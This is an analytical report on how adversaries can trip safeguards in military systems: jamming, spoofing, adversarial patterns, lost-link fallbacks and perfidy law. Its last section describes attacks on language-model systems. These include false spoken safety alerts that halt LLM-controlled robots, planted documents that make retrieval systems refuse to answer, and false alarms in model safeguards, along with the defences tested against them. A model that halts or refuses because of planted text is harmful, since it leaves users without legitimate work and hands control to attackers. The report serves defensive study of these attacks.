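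Soldiers already exploit this kind of restraint in human opponents by dressing as civilians. In November 2025, the Kyiv Independent's *Russian soldiers fighting disguised as civilians in Pokrovsk, Ukraine's military says* reported a Ukrainian brigade commander's account of the tactic. A Ukrainian corps told Militarnyi, in *Russian Troops Use “Goat” Tactic*, that the aim was to avoid drones and artillery. In Forces News' *Perfidy in Pokrovsk*, a Ukrainian officer explains that troops cannot fire on civilians, yet some people in civilian clothes join gunfights. These accounts come mainly from the Ukrainian side, although a German journalist also published video of the disguised soldiers. They show that troops under drone surveillance have a reason to look like civilians, but they describe restraint by people and don't show that the disguise has fooled software.

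How easily an enemy can trip such a safeguard depends partly on how reliable the law or public opinion requires it to be. Sparrow sets out three possible standards. A weapon might have to recognise surrender as well as soldiers actually do, as well as they would if they made every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. A weapon built to the last standard would have to hold its fire at even a faint sign of surrender, which would make it the easiest to deceive.

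Clearer signs could reduce honest mistakes. A weapon that navigates by radar may not detect a red cross painted on a roof. *A next-generation protective emblem* (2024) examines emblems that would work across several frequencies, with autonomous weapons in mind. A sign that every sensor can read would protect real ambulances better. But an enemy could copy the sign unless it could be authenticated, and a single copy might work against every weapon that recognised it.

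### Ruses, perfidy and machines

The laws of war permit a good deal of deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful *ruses*. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which it defines as leading an enemy to believe that they are legally entitled to protection, or obliged to give it, with intent to betray that trust. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, concludes that countermeasures against military AI are generally lawful ruses. Transmitting a false airport position, for example, involves no claim to legal protection.

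Separate rules forbid the misuse of recognised emblems and flags of truce, even if no one is hurt. Price (2020) gives the example of a small party sent out under a flag of truce only to delay the enemy. This would meet the treaty's definition of perfidy but would not break the ban on killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy. It would still be illegal as a misuse of the flag.

| Deception | Probable legal position |
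|---|---|
| A false satellite position sends a drone home | Lawful ruse |
| A painted pattern makes software read a tank as a rock | Lawful ruse |
| Troops show a white flag only to gain time | Unlawful misuse of the flag |
| Troops feign surrender and then kill | Prohibited perfidy |
| A signal that only software reads as "medical" precedes a deadly attack | Disputed |
| A signal that only software reads as "medical" makes a weapon turn away, and no attack follows | Unclear |

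Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. Price discusses a hypothetical attack in which malware kills officials by posing as a legitimate update for their pacemakers. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought this attack would break the rule on perfidy, while others held that perfidy must betray the confidence of a human being.

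Price sides with the minority, mainly because of the wording. An "adversary" is a person or a group of people, computers have no beliefs, and both the American statute on military commissions and the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price also argues that a wider definition would restrict cyber operations too much, because almost everything in cyberspace is civilian and hiding there usually means looking civilian.

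Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, notes that scholars have generally understood belief, confidence and trust to require a conscious mind. Kwik preferred this view in 2024, reasoning that a machine only executes its programming and so cannot be fooled. In 2026 both took the opposite position in the Lieber Institute paper on AI-on-AI perfidy, written with Samuel White. They argue that a system relies on a protected signal, in the legal sense, if the signal causes it to hold fire as the law requires. The rule against perfidy exists to keep such signals trustworthy, and a false signal does the same damage whether a soldier or a computer receives it.

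The rule's wording favours Price, while its purpose favours the 2026 paper. Neither cites a court decision, and the United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol. The dispute matters less while people still approve attacks. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, a false offer of surrender can be perfidious even if the soldiers killed in the resulting ambush never saw it, because it deceived whoever sent them. An operator who cancels a strike because the software labels a convoy "medical" has likewise been deceived. The dispute becomes decisive when the weapon acts on the label before anyone sees it.

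The ban on perfidy does not cover an enemy who only wants to make a weapon stop, and the rules on emblems may not cover signals that only a machine can read. The *Tallinn Manual* experts could not agree on whether an email from a false Red Cross address counts as misuse of the emblem. Kwik considers an enemy who tricks a weapon's software into detecting dozens of civilians on the roof of a military building, so that the expected harm seems too great for a lawful attack. Using real civilians this way would be illegal human shielding. Kwik's first instinct is that imaginary civilians are not human shields, because nobody is put in danger, but there are arguments for both positions.

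Under Kwik's legal framework, an enemy who makes a weapon hold fire usually isn't carrying out an attack, so the law treats this more leniently than redirecting the weapon's fire. An enemy who foreseeably redirects the fire is carrying out an attack and must take precautions to protect civilians.

Proving intent may also be difficult. Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) raises the possibility that a system could learn to misuse protected signs without being told to. The 2026 paper limits its conclusion to deliberate deception by the people who design or direct a system, and warns that a state could blame the machine's learning. Records from the deceived weapon would help investigators, but Sparrow points out that a feigned surrender might go unpunished if the weapon was destroyed before it could transmit its footage.

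### What a false trigger requires

An enemy can imitate civilians by dressing like them, but this works only against an opponent who spares civilians. To send a drone a false position, an enemy needs a transmitter with a line of sight to the drone's receiver, but not access to the drone's software. According to C4ADS, the equipment once cost tens of thousands of dollars, but by 2019 the parts cost less than $350. C4ADS studied only civilian receivers, however. Military receivers that use encrypted signals are harder to deceive, provided their operators keep the encryption keys up to date.

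Stopping a drone takes less skill than steering it. In 2013, researchers from the University of Texas led a yacht off course with false signals that changed too gradually to set off its alarms. An enemy who wants to stop a drone by setting off its navigation monitor doesn't need to be so subtle, since a sudden jump in its apparent position may be enough.

Deceiving recognition software is harder. Researchers can compute patterns that cause a model to misidentify what it sees, and Kwik points out that an enemy can place such a pattern in the surroundings without any access to the system. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested how much an attacker would need to know about the model. Their simple image classifier was right 73 per cent of the time before any attack. Attacks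 designed with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent, and attacks made without access to its design or training data cut it to 18 per cent.

The results were much weaker outdoors. The RAND team put printed patterns on a Jeep, filmed it from a drone and ran three detection models on the video. When the researchers added the patterns digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed versions confused the models at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve them clearly. The team also had full knowledge of the models, which a real enemy would rarely have. It estimated that the patterns might have to be as large as football fields to work at the distances from which military aircraft watch a target.

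Zhang and colleagues studied how to hide an object and left decoys and false alarms for later work. Hiding is harder than setting off a false alarm because it has to succeed almost all the time, while a false alarm might have to succeed only once. The researchers calculated that even a pattern that worked in 99 per cent of frames would fail to hide the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds of video. If a pattern made software detect a protected symbol in 1 per cent of frames, a weapon set to call off its attack after one such detection would do so after 3.3 seconds on average.

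Requiring three consecutive frames, as Ganiuly and colleagues did for braking, would raise the average to about nine hours if frames were independent. The real increase would be smaller because a pattern that works in one frame is likely to work in the next. The RAND trial is therefore good evidence that hiding from airborne cameras is hard, but it doesn't show how hard it is to set off a sensitive safeguard.

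Assessments of the wider threat differ. Saltini's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (2024) argues that breaching AI systems does not necessarily take much expertise or money, so even small states and armed groups could do it. The commentary reports no trials, and it covers intrusions into networks and training data as well as deceptive inputs. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that academic attacks on models may fail in real conditions and that ordinary cyber attacks are often more practical for someone who already has network access. Both treat computer intrusion as a serious threat, and neither reports how often false triggers succeed in the field.

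DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has acknowledged this gap. Its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a 24-month programme to test autonomous ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises, calls the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown". The programme was still at an early stage in February 2026, when *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract to develop the programme's testing tools.

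## Can an enemy force autonomous weapons to shut down or fall back?

Jamming a drone's radio takes less skill than fooling its camera. What the enemy gains depends on what the weapon does next.

### From a weak signal to a lost link

A control link rarely fails all at once. In *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, a NASA study of large civil drones, Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues compare a failing link to a phone call on a train entering a tunnel, where words drop out before the call ends. The software therefore needs a rule for when to treat the link as lost.

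In one lost-link procedure, a timer starts when the link degrades. If the link is still bad when the timer runs out, the drone treats the link as lost and changes its transponder code to alert air traffic controllers. It usually stays on its current route for a set period, which gives controllers time to move other aircraft. It then begins its contingency route, which may lead to its destination, another airport or a holding point. If the link comes back, the pilot and the controllers agree on how to return the drone to its original plan.

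A 2020 proposal to the International Civil Aviation Organization set the timer at 30 seconds near airports and four minutes elsewhere. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in 30 seconds and 12 kilometres in four minutes, and nobody can command it during that time. In war, the timer also determines how long an enemy must jam the drone. Brief interference can end a mission if the timer is short, but a drone with a long timer may fly out of the jammed area before it reacts. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems in Contested Environments* (Haider, 2014), a study for a NATO-affiliated centre, puts the range of commercial ground jammers at 3 to 5 kilometres in towns and up to 20 in the country. At 50 metres per second, a drone would cross a circle of 5 kilometres' radius in 200 seconds, within the four minutes, but would take more than 13 minutes to cross one of 20 kilometres'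 radius.

Military drones follow a similar sequence. According to Haider, those flown by satellite usually continue to their next waypoint if the link drops briefly. If it stays down longer, some climb, circle upwards or turn back to regain contact. If that fails, some return to base or fly to another recovery site, and some smaller types descend by parachute where they are.

A drone often cannot detect whether it is under attack. Haider cites an analysis of commercial satellite links over 16 months of the Iraq war, which found 50 cases of interference with military communications. Investigators confirmed only five as hostile.

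Large drones are also harder to cut off than small ones. Their satellite antennas point upwards, away from jammers on the ground, so an enemy would need a jammer in the air or in space to reach them directly. An enemy can also jam the satellite itself, and civilian satellites have fewer defences than military ones. *Accelerating Change*, an article by Yuji and Bryce, two members of a US Air Force drone unit, calls the dependence on civilian satellites an "Achilles heel". Drones are most exposed during take-off and landing, when many use a direct radio link and have little time to recover from losing it.

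### What each response gives an enemy

| What the weapon does without a link | What the enemy gains | What the enemy does not gain |
|---|---|---|
| Waits or circles | Time, and a target that stays in one area | A lasting stop, if the link returns |
| Returns to base | The end of the mission, and perhaps a clue to where the base is | The loss of the drone |
| Lands where it is | The end of the mission, and perhaps the drone | Certainty about where it lands |
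| Destroys itself | The loss of the drone | Its technology and data |
| Carries on with reconnaissance | An interruption in live video and commands | An end to the recording |
| Carries on with an attack | The removal of the person who could call it off | Protection from the attack |

Jamming a drone's link for a few minutes can prevent hours of surveillance. Suppose a drone needs 40 minutes to reach its search area, can stay there for two hours, and turns back after three minutes without a link. If an enemy jams the link for three minutes as the drone arrives, the drone loses its two hours of surveillance and flies 80 minutes there and back for nothing. Another drone nearby may be able to take over, as Haider notes, unless the jamming affects it too.

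Air safety rules make these responses predictable on purpose. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's definition of a lost link, reproduced in Angle of Attack's *Lost Link (LL)*, the aircraft is expected to perform a "predictable or planned maneuver". Controllers cannot give orders to a drone that has lost its link, so they need to know where it will go to keep other aircraft away. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* treats the differences between manufacturers' procedures as a problem for this reason.

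An enemy that knows how drones fall back can also wait beneath their route home, and it can learn how they react by jamming them. Watling and Sylvia (2025) explain in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* that some communications systems switch to a reserve mode when jammed, or stop imitating another type of system, which helps an enemy identify and track them later. A force could make its drones less predictable, but its own pilots and air defence crews would still need to know where the drones were going.

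The fallback mode may also rely on less trustworthy data than the normal mode. According to Haider, some military receivers can switch to open civilian satellite signals when jamming blocks the encrypted ones. The receiver still produces a position, but an enemy can falsify it. A receiver that does not use open signals avoids this danger, but during jamming the drone must navigate by its other sensors.

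### The drone that came down in Iran

On 4 December 2011, Iran announced that it had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth drone on a mission for the CIA. Iran's military first said it had shot the drone down, then said it had captured it through electronic or cyber warfare. Iranian television showed an aircraft with little visible damage.

The detailed Iranian account comes from an unnamed engineer in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. According to the engineer, Iranian specialists first cut the drone's communications. Its autopilot then used satellite navigation to head home, and the specialists fed it false positions until it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. In this version, an availability attack on the link forced the drone into its fallback mode, and an integrity attack then exploited that mode.

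American officials blamed a malfunction. ABC News reported that a Pentagon spokesman said there was no sign of "hostile activity of any kind". General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, later told Reuters that the service knew the cause and that Iran had nothing to do with it, according to SecurityWeek, but the Air Force would not release the details. But a former intelligence official said the CIA had been unable to reproduce the malfunction, according to Iran Times, which cited Fox News. An unnamed official quoted by the Washington Free Beacon pointed to American reports that Iran had spoofed the drone.

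Dawn (2011) reported that a key reason American officials suspected a malfunction was that the RQ-170 would have returned to base automatically if it had lost its link. The drone's failure to return is weak evidence of a malfunction, because a false position could also explain it. In the Iranian account, the automatic return itself brought the drone down.

Outside specialists doubted both sides' accounts. Schneier (2011), in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*, thought that a simple malfunction made little sense, but that an Iranian takeover would imply a serious failure of security design. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith doubted the engineer's story. Owano (2011), in *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer*, reported that some satellite navigation specialists considered the method technically possible but unlikely. American aeronautical engineers objected that the RQ-170 navigated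 mainly by its motion sensors, which a false satellite signal does not directly affect. Iran would also have had to detect the stealth aircraft before attacking it, which John Bumgarner, of a non-profit cyber warfare institute, said would be "almost like science fiction" (Iran Times).

The drone's condition is also disputed. American officials told ABC News that it had not landed intact, which makes a smooth landing under Iranian guidance less likely but does not rule out other forms of interference. Flight records might resolve the question, but neither government has published any. Iran had reason to claim a technical triumph, and the United States had reason to deny a vulnerability. *Cyberspace Operations*, a later paper from Haider's centre, JAPCC, describes spoofing as one of two popular theories. The Iranian account therefore plausibly describes how an enemy might exploit a return procedure,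 but it has not been confirmed.

A US Air Force advisory board had already warned of "link vulnerabilities, and lost-link events" in April 2011, UAS Vision reported after the capture. American officials said that the drones had no self-destruct mechanism, according to the News Tribune. Such a mechanism might have kept the RQ-170 out of Iranian hands, but if it had reacted to a lost link, an enemy could also have used jamming to destroy the drone.

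### Shells that do not explode

Guided munitions have fallback modes too. The American Excalibur artillery shell steers by GPS, the US satellite navigation system, with motion sensors as a backup. *Excalibur Family of Artillery Projectiles*, a 2004 assessment by the Pentagon's test office, describes how the shell should respond to jamming. If the enemy jams GPS only near the target, the shell continues on its motion sensors. If jamming prevents it from picking up GPS at all during flight, it follows an unguided path and does not explode on landing. Gunners aim so that this path ends where an unexploded shell can safely fall.

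A rule that disarms a shell if it loses its guidance signal protects civilians and friendly troops. It also lets an enemy disarm the shell by blocking the signal early enough.

Excalibur's success rate in Ukraine fell steeply after Russian jamming. Watling and Sylvia put it at 70 per cent when the shells first arrived and 6 per cent by August 2023. Online.ua's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* reported on research into nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The share of confirmed hits fell from a high of 55 per cent to 7 per cent in July and 6 per cent in August, which raised the number of shells Ukraine needed for each hit from about two to about seventeen.

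The Washington Post, which obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments in 2024, reported a similar fall, from more than 50 per cent to less than 10. These assessments also attributed the fall to jamming, with the caveat that crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and nobody observed where many of them landed. The reports may draw on the same data, so their agreement is not strong confirmation. They also do not distinguish live shells that missed from shells that stayed inert. The 2004 assessment describes a shell still in development, and later versions may have behaved differently.

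The shell had done much better in tests. The US Army fired a newer version in Arizona in early 2014, and it met its 10-metre accuracy requirement with or without jamming, according to *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E. Half of all the shells landed within 2 metres of the aim point. The contrast suggests the test did not reproduce the conditions Ukraine later faced. By 2024, Ukrainian crews had stopped using Excalibur, partly because it took longer to prepare than ordinary shells, and the United States had stopped sending it.

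RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* (2023) explains that jamming threatened the accuracy of Ukraine's JDAM bombs, which also use GPS, but did not stop them from working. The Washington Post reported misses of between 20 metres and 1.2 kilometres within weeks of the bombs' introduction in February 2023. The manufacturer improved the guidance that May, Russia increased its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate was above 60 per cent for much of the year. A bomb that still explodes keeps some military value when it misses narrowly, but it is also more dangerous to anyone living near the target than a shell that lands inert.

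Other weapons performed better. Nearly 90 per cent of the GBU-39 bombs that Ukraine dropped from aircraft hit their targets, according to the same assessments. Ukrainian officials considered the British Storm Shadow missile less vulnerable to jamming because it has two means of navigation besides GPS. One of them compares the ground with a stored map, so it still works when GPS is jammed.

### Bombs that had no time to arm

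An enemy can also trip a safeguard without any electronics. Bombs throw fragments upwards, so one that explodes beneath a low-flying aircraft may destroy it. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site, explains that designers prevent this with fuzes that arm only after a delay, which gives the aircraft time to get clear.

During the Falklands War of 1982, Argentine pilots attacked British ships from very low altitude. *Argentinian Skyhawk*, a short history of one of their aircraft, attributes a series of unexploded bombs to pilots dropping them so low that the fuzes did not always have time to arm. According to the History Learning Site, bombs that failed to explode hit the warships Antrim, Brilliant and Broadsword on 21 May alone.

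Ignoring air resistance, a bomb released in level flight falls a distance of

h = ½gt²

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared and t is the time since release. A fuze with a three-second delay, for example, needs a drop of about 44 metres. A bomb released at 20 metres hits the ship after two seconds, before the fuze has armed.

The British ships' Sea Dart missiles worked well against high-flying aircraft but less well against low ones, which gave the Argentine pilots a reason to fly low. Flying low made the pilots safer but gave their bombs' fuzes less time to arm. There is no sign that the British planned this effect. The bombs were still dangerous, and on 23 May one that exploded late destroyed HMS Antelope.

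These popular histories do not establish how many bombs failed because of the arming delay rather than for other reasons, but the mechanism is well understood. A shorter delay would have armed more bombs but put the aircraft at greater risk. Bombs with a braking device were another solution, because they fall further behind the aircraft and take longer to land, but the Argentines did not always use them.

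### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

CSIS estimates that drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most small drones there need continuous contact with an operator to fly, find targets and attack. If jamming, distance or terrain breaks the link, most crash or drift off course, which makes them useless even without a formal shutdown.

Both armies have responded by moving more of the work onto the drones themselves. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reported that by November 2024, Ukraine was using dozens of domestically made AI systems to guide drones to their targets without a pilot. In early tests, the automated drones were far more likely to hit, but only a small share of the fleet had the technology. By 2026, according to CSIS, target recognition and navigation assistance were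 routine in Ukraine. Nobody had yet fielded a drone that could plan its route, find a target and choose how to strike it entirely on its own. CSIS considers Russia the closest, although it also describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous.

CSIS does not give a figure for drones lost to jamming or for attacks completed without a link, so its account shows the direction of the change but not its size. Staffing is a cause as well as jamming, because a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, and automation would let the same number of people fly more drones. Some units avoid jamming without autonomy by steering drones through a long optical fibre.

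Drones that carry AI can respond very differently to losing the link to their operators. With some, the operator selects a vehicle and the software follows it for the final stretch after jamming cuts the signal, so a person has still chosen the target. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, describes more independent drones that revert to preset tasks when they lose contact, flying to assigned areas and searching their video for listed types of enemy equipment. If such a drone can also attack without an operator's approval, losing the link turns it into an autonomous weapon.

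### Stopping the weapon or removing its supervisor

Jamming can therefore either stop an attack or remove human supervision from it, depending on what the weapon does by default when it loses its link. Suppose a force sends 100 drones against targets that operators have approved, and jamming cuts 60 of the links before the final approach. Suppose also that operators with a working link would call off 5 per cent of the attacks, because civilians have appeared or the target has turned out to be wrong.

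If the drones turn back when they lose their links, none of the 60 jammed drones attacks. This prevents three attacks that the operators would have stopped, but also 57 that they would have allowed. If the drones carry on, all 60 attack, and the operators can no longer stop those three, though better recognition software might prevent some of them.

The balance depends on the place, the target and how recently an operator approved the target. In a town where operators would call off 30 per cent of attacks, carrying on would let 18 unwanted attacks proceed instead of three. Against ships far from any civilian traffic, the number might be close to zero. An operator who approved a target ten seconds before the link failed knows more about the scene than one who approved it an hour earlier.

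Directive 3000.09 allows either default, stopping or continuing, when a weapon loses its link. An approved autonomous weapon may continue if it stays within its commander's limits, but those limits do not replace an operator's judgement about new events, such as a bus driving into view.

An enemy who knows how drones are set to respond to jamming can plan around it. If the drones turn back, jamming protects whatever lies behind the jammer. If they carry on, it offers little physical protection, but it may cause a wrongful strike that damages the attacker politically. Jamming also cuts off the live video, so the attacker may learn of the mistake late or not at all.

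### Using the owner's off switch

To use a weapon's remote-disable command, an enemy would have to send a command that the weapon accepts, whereas a jammer only has to block messages. The enemy would need to reach the weapon's receiver and pass as its owner, usually by obtaining secret keys or controlling a computer that holds them. A supplier may also be able to disable the weapon remotely, but that is more a problem of trust between allies and companies than an opportunity for the enemy.

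Good encryption makes it difficult to attack the radio link. Haider judged that sufficiently long and complex keys made links virtually immune to real-time exploitation, but noted in 2014 that not all drones encrypted their links. Militants in Iraq had used software that cost as little as $25.95 to watch video from American Predator drones. This did not let them control the drones because, as Schneier pointed out, commands travel on a different channel, which he assumed had strong encryption.

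The computers on the ground may be easier to reach. A virus that recorded keystrokes infected American drone control stations in 2011, although such stations are not normally connected to the public internet. Haider blames much of the failure to keep military and public networks separate on improper use of discs and removable drives, and rates the stations' vulnerability to cyber attack as high. An enemy who controlled the right computer could send a disable order that would pass the weapon's technical checks, though an infection does not by itself give an enemy command of a drone.

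An attack on a satellite internet service used by the Ukrainian military shows how an enemy can disable equipment through its owner's controls. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers entered the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT service. They sent legitimate management commands that overwrote data in tens of thousands of modems and knocked them offline. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. The attack disabled modems rather than weapons, and the commands were not designed as an off switch.

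Neither the Iranian account of the RQ-170 nor the reports of jammed munitions in Ukraine involve a disable command, so they are not evidence that an enemy has used one against a weapon. They do not rule it out either, and a force that lost weapons this way would have good reason not to disclose it.

Designers can require a weapon to get fresh permission from its owner every few minutes, so that stopping it does not depend on a stop command getting through. An enemy can then stop the weapon without any secret keys by jamming the permission signal. If the weapon instead runs until it receives a stop command, an enemy can jam that command and keep the weapon running when its owner wants it to stop.

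## Can an enemy stall language-model systems by setting off their caution?

An enemy has to get words into a language model's input to stall it, just as a jammer has to get a transmitter within range of a drone. The words could be in a captured document, on a web page that feeds an intelligence summary, or in a shout that a robot's software transcribes.

### How caution becomes a trigger

A language model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any outside material the task involves as one sequence of text. Labels usually mark where each part came from, but nothing forces the model to give each part the right authority. It learned from examples how much authority to give, and it sometimes gets this wrong. It learned in the same way to decline certain subjects and to take warnings of danger seriously. A passage about weapons in a captured manual can therefore trigger the refusal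 that developers intended for a user with criminal plans.

The response depends on the system. A chatbot declines to answer, and a robot halts. An *agent*, a model that carries out a task step by step with software tools, may ask a person to confirm a harmless step and then ask again at the next one. If an enemy planted the text, the enemy has forced the system to stop in each case.

An attack that sets off a model's caution makes the model do what its developers wanted, but at the wrong time, so a safeguard that looks for harmful output won't detect the attack. This differs from the better-known integrity attacks on language models, which get a model to do something its developers forbid.

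### A household robot and false alerts

The most direct test is in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026). The researchers put four vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in charge of a simulated household robot. At each decision, the model received a computer-generated picture of a home, a task such as fetching a bottle, the conversation so far and a transcript of audio the robot had picked up. It then chose one of 25 actions. The researchers inserted short false safety alerts into the transcript. Of the fifteen alerts they used, some were orders to stop, in English or Chinese, and the rest were reports of a hazard.

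Without a false alert, the models stopped the robot less than 0.5 per cent of the time. With a false alert, the rate depended heavily on the wording. Averaged over all models, prompts and set-ups, it was 1.7 per cent for the weakest alert and 33.9 per cent for the strongest. Direct orders stopped the robot most often. Reports of hazards that the camera could have confirmed rarely stopped it, apparently because the picture showed nothing wrong. One report of a fault that no camera could see stopped it 10.9 per cent of the time.

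The paper's headline rate of 98.3 per cent is for Google's Gemini-3-Flash after three different alerts at a single decision, according to the detailed results, although the introduction attributes it to conversations of several turns. In some set-ups, one well-chosen alert stopped Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen3-VL in up to 100 per cent of trials. In four-turn conversations the peak was 87.0 per cent, for Qwen, about three times that model's average rate at single decisions. The 98.3 per cent comes from the most effective alerts, while the range of 1.7 to 33.9 per cent also covers robots with defences. An enemy who knew nothing about the robot and picked an alert at random would succeed much less often than the peak rates suggest.

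Different alerts worked better than the same alert repeated. Three different alerts stopped the robot in 79.2 per cent of trials with the model InternVL3.5, against 29.2 per cent for one alert given three times. For Gemini the figures were 98.3 and 80.0 per cent. Across the four models, varied alerts were 1.0 to 2.7 times as effective as repeated ones, lower than the two to eight times that Steinberg and Gal state in their text. With two of the models, repeating an alert stopped the robot less often than giving it once.

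Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different alerts as independent evidence of one emergency, much as an engineer would trust two sensors more than one. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. They cited at least two kinds of signal in 63 per cent of the stops after different alerts, compared with 46 per cent after repeated alerts. If Steinberg and Gal are right, the robot has a common-cause failure, because all the apparently independent warnings come from the same loudspeaker.

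### What the defences gave up

The researchers tried seven versions of the robot's standing instructions. One was a baseline that treated sound as trustworthy, and the other six each added a rule. The table shows the results for the five most effective alerts. "Any disruption" counts hard stops, unnecessary calls to a person, and replies in which the robot acknowledges the alert instead of continuing its task.

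| Rule in the robot's instructions | Hard stops, average of four models | Any disruption, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 67.6% | 45–96% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 57.8% | 44–100% |
| Check the alert against the camera | 30.6% | 11–86% |
| Slow down and alert the operator, but do not stop | 24.2% | 25–100% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 14–100% |
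| Ignore all sound | 11.7% | 5–98% |
| Wait for three consistent alerts | 9.1% | 5–87% |

The rule about a registered voice did little because the model received only a transcript and could not verify the voice. Telling the robot to ignore sound worked well for Gemini. Under the same rule, Qwen stopped in only 10 per cent of trials but acknowledged the alert in another 88 per cent, usually replying that it would not act on it.

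The wider measure probably overstates the harm. An acknowledgement takes the robot only one step, so keeping it from its work requires a steady supply of alerts. The measure also counts it as a disruption when the robot alerts its operator, which one of the rules told it to do. Qwen also made needless acknowledgements when there was no false alert. Steinberg and Gal subtract these and attribute only 31.5 of Qwen's 98 percentage points to the alerts, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how often Qwen made them unprompted.

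More seriously, the rule to ignore sound also made the robot ignore real danger. Hazard retention, which measures how far a model still responds to genuine hazards, fell below 7 per cent in all four models. The researchers found no rule that reduced false stops without also weakening the response to real hazards. A true warning and a false one can use exactly the same words, so no instruction about words can separate them. The same difficulty arises with Al-Eryani's monitor when one set of readings fits both a safe state and an unsafe one.

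Having the operator type commands helped more cleanly. With only background sound going through the transcript, a single false alert stopped the robot in 2.2 to 3.9 per cent of trials, depending on the model, compared with 4.9 to 14.0 per cent when commands and background sound shared the audio route. But elsewhere the paper describes this comparison as if the false alert had arrived in the operator's typed message, which would be a different test. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain.

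Steinberg and Gal found that removing safety training from a version of Qwen did not make it less vulnerable to false alerts, which stopped the robot 14.5 per cent of the time, against 13.8 per cent for the ordinary version. Even without a false alert, the altered model disrupted its own work in 65 to 95 per cent of decisions. This suggests that the stops come from a general readiness to follow instructions rather than from the training that teaches a model to refuse, although the researchers tested only one model this way.

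### Other ways to freeze a robot

*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 58 studies of attacks on robots and similar machines and 61 of defences, published up to mid-August 2026. It groups the false alerts with other attacks on a robot's ability to act. In one of these, FreezeVLA, researchers altered camera images so that the model controlling the robot stopped issuing actions. Steinberg and Gal report that this worked 76.2 per cent of the time. FreezeVLA requires the attacker to compute the right image, whereas a false alert uses ordinary language. Another attack in the group, SilentDrift, adds small errors to the robot's movements, which build up over a long task.

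An enemy could also attack the network or the remote computers that run the model, or use one captured robot to send false messages to the rest. Researchers have studied these routes less. Only 6 of the 58 attack studies and 2 of the 61 defence studies cover networks and outside services, though Liu and colleagues caution that the number of papers on a threat does not measure how dangerous it is.

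The survey also covers monitors that check each action just before the robot carries it out. An overly cautious monitor may often stop the robot needlessly, and a large model may be too slow to supervise fast movements. Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers to report task success, delay and the number of interventions alongside any gain in safety. Steinberg and Gal's experiment partly meets this standard, since it shows how often false alerts interrupted a decision but not how much longer a whole task took.

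### Documents that block an answer

Military staff are more likely to use language models in a *retrieval system*, which searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and passes them to a model that writes the answer. An intelligence section might use one to answer questions from thousands of field reports. An enemy who can get a document into the collection can try to use it to make the model refuse to answer.

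Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (*Machine Against the RAG*, 2024) tested six small, openly available models by adding a single document to collections of millions. The document blocked 28 to 73 per cent of the questions that the system had answered before, depending on the model and the collection. These figures cover every failure to answer, including replies that the information was missing, so caution does not explain all of them.

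The attack also required the attacker to know the exact question in advance and to keep querying the system while adjusting the document. Each document affected only the question it was made for, and documents made for one of the six models blocked no more than 19 per cent of questions when used on another. The researchers also made documents for three commercial models, which blocked one to three questions out of ten, but the sample was too small to show much.

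In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) targeted caution more directly by planting short texts on forbidden subjects. Across eight models and three collections, this stopped the models from answering between 19 and 97 per cent of questions. When the researchers knew nothing about the search software, GPT-4, the strongest model tested, failed on about 79 per cent of questions from one collection and about 25 per cent from each of the other two. All eight models are now old. The planted texts also contained instructions directing the model to the forbidden subject, so the results partly measure how readily a model follows instructions hidden in a document. Developers have been working to reduce this weakness.

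Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher safety scores were more vulnerable to blocking, which exploits the refusal to discuss forbidden subjects that models learn in safety training. Removing safety training made almost no difference in the household experiment, where the attack relied on robots obeying an order to stop. A force that chose a model with fewer refusals might therefore make its document search harder to block but leave its robots as easy to stop as before.

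Separate safeguards around a model can fail in a similar way. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that trigger false alarms in a safeguard so that it blocks legitimate requests, either by adding text to the request or by corrupting training data. Manually checking the user's software and settings can remove the added text, so it is easier to deal with than a document hidden among millions.

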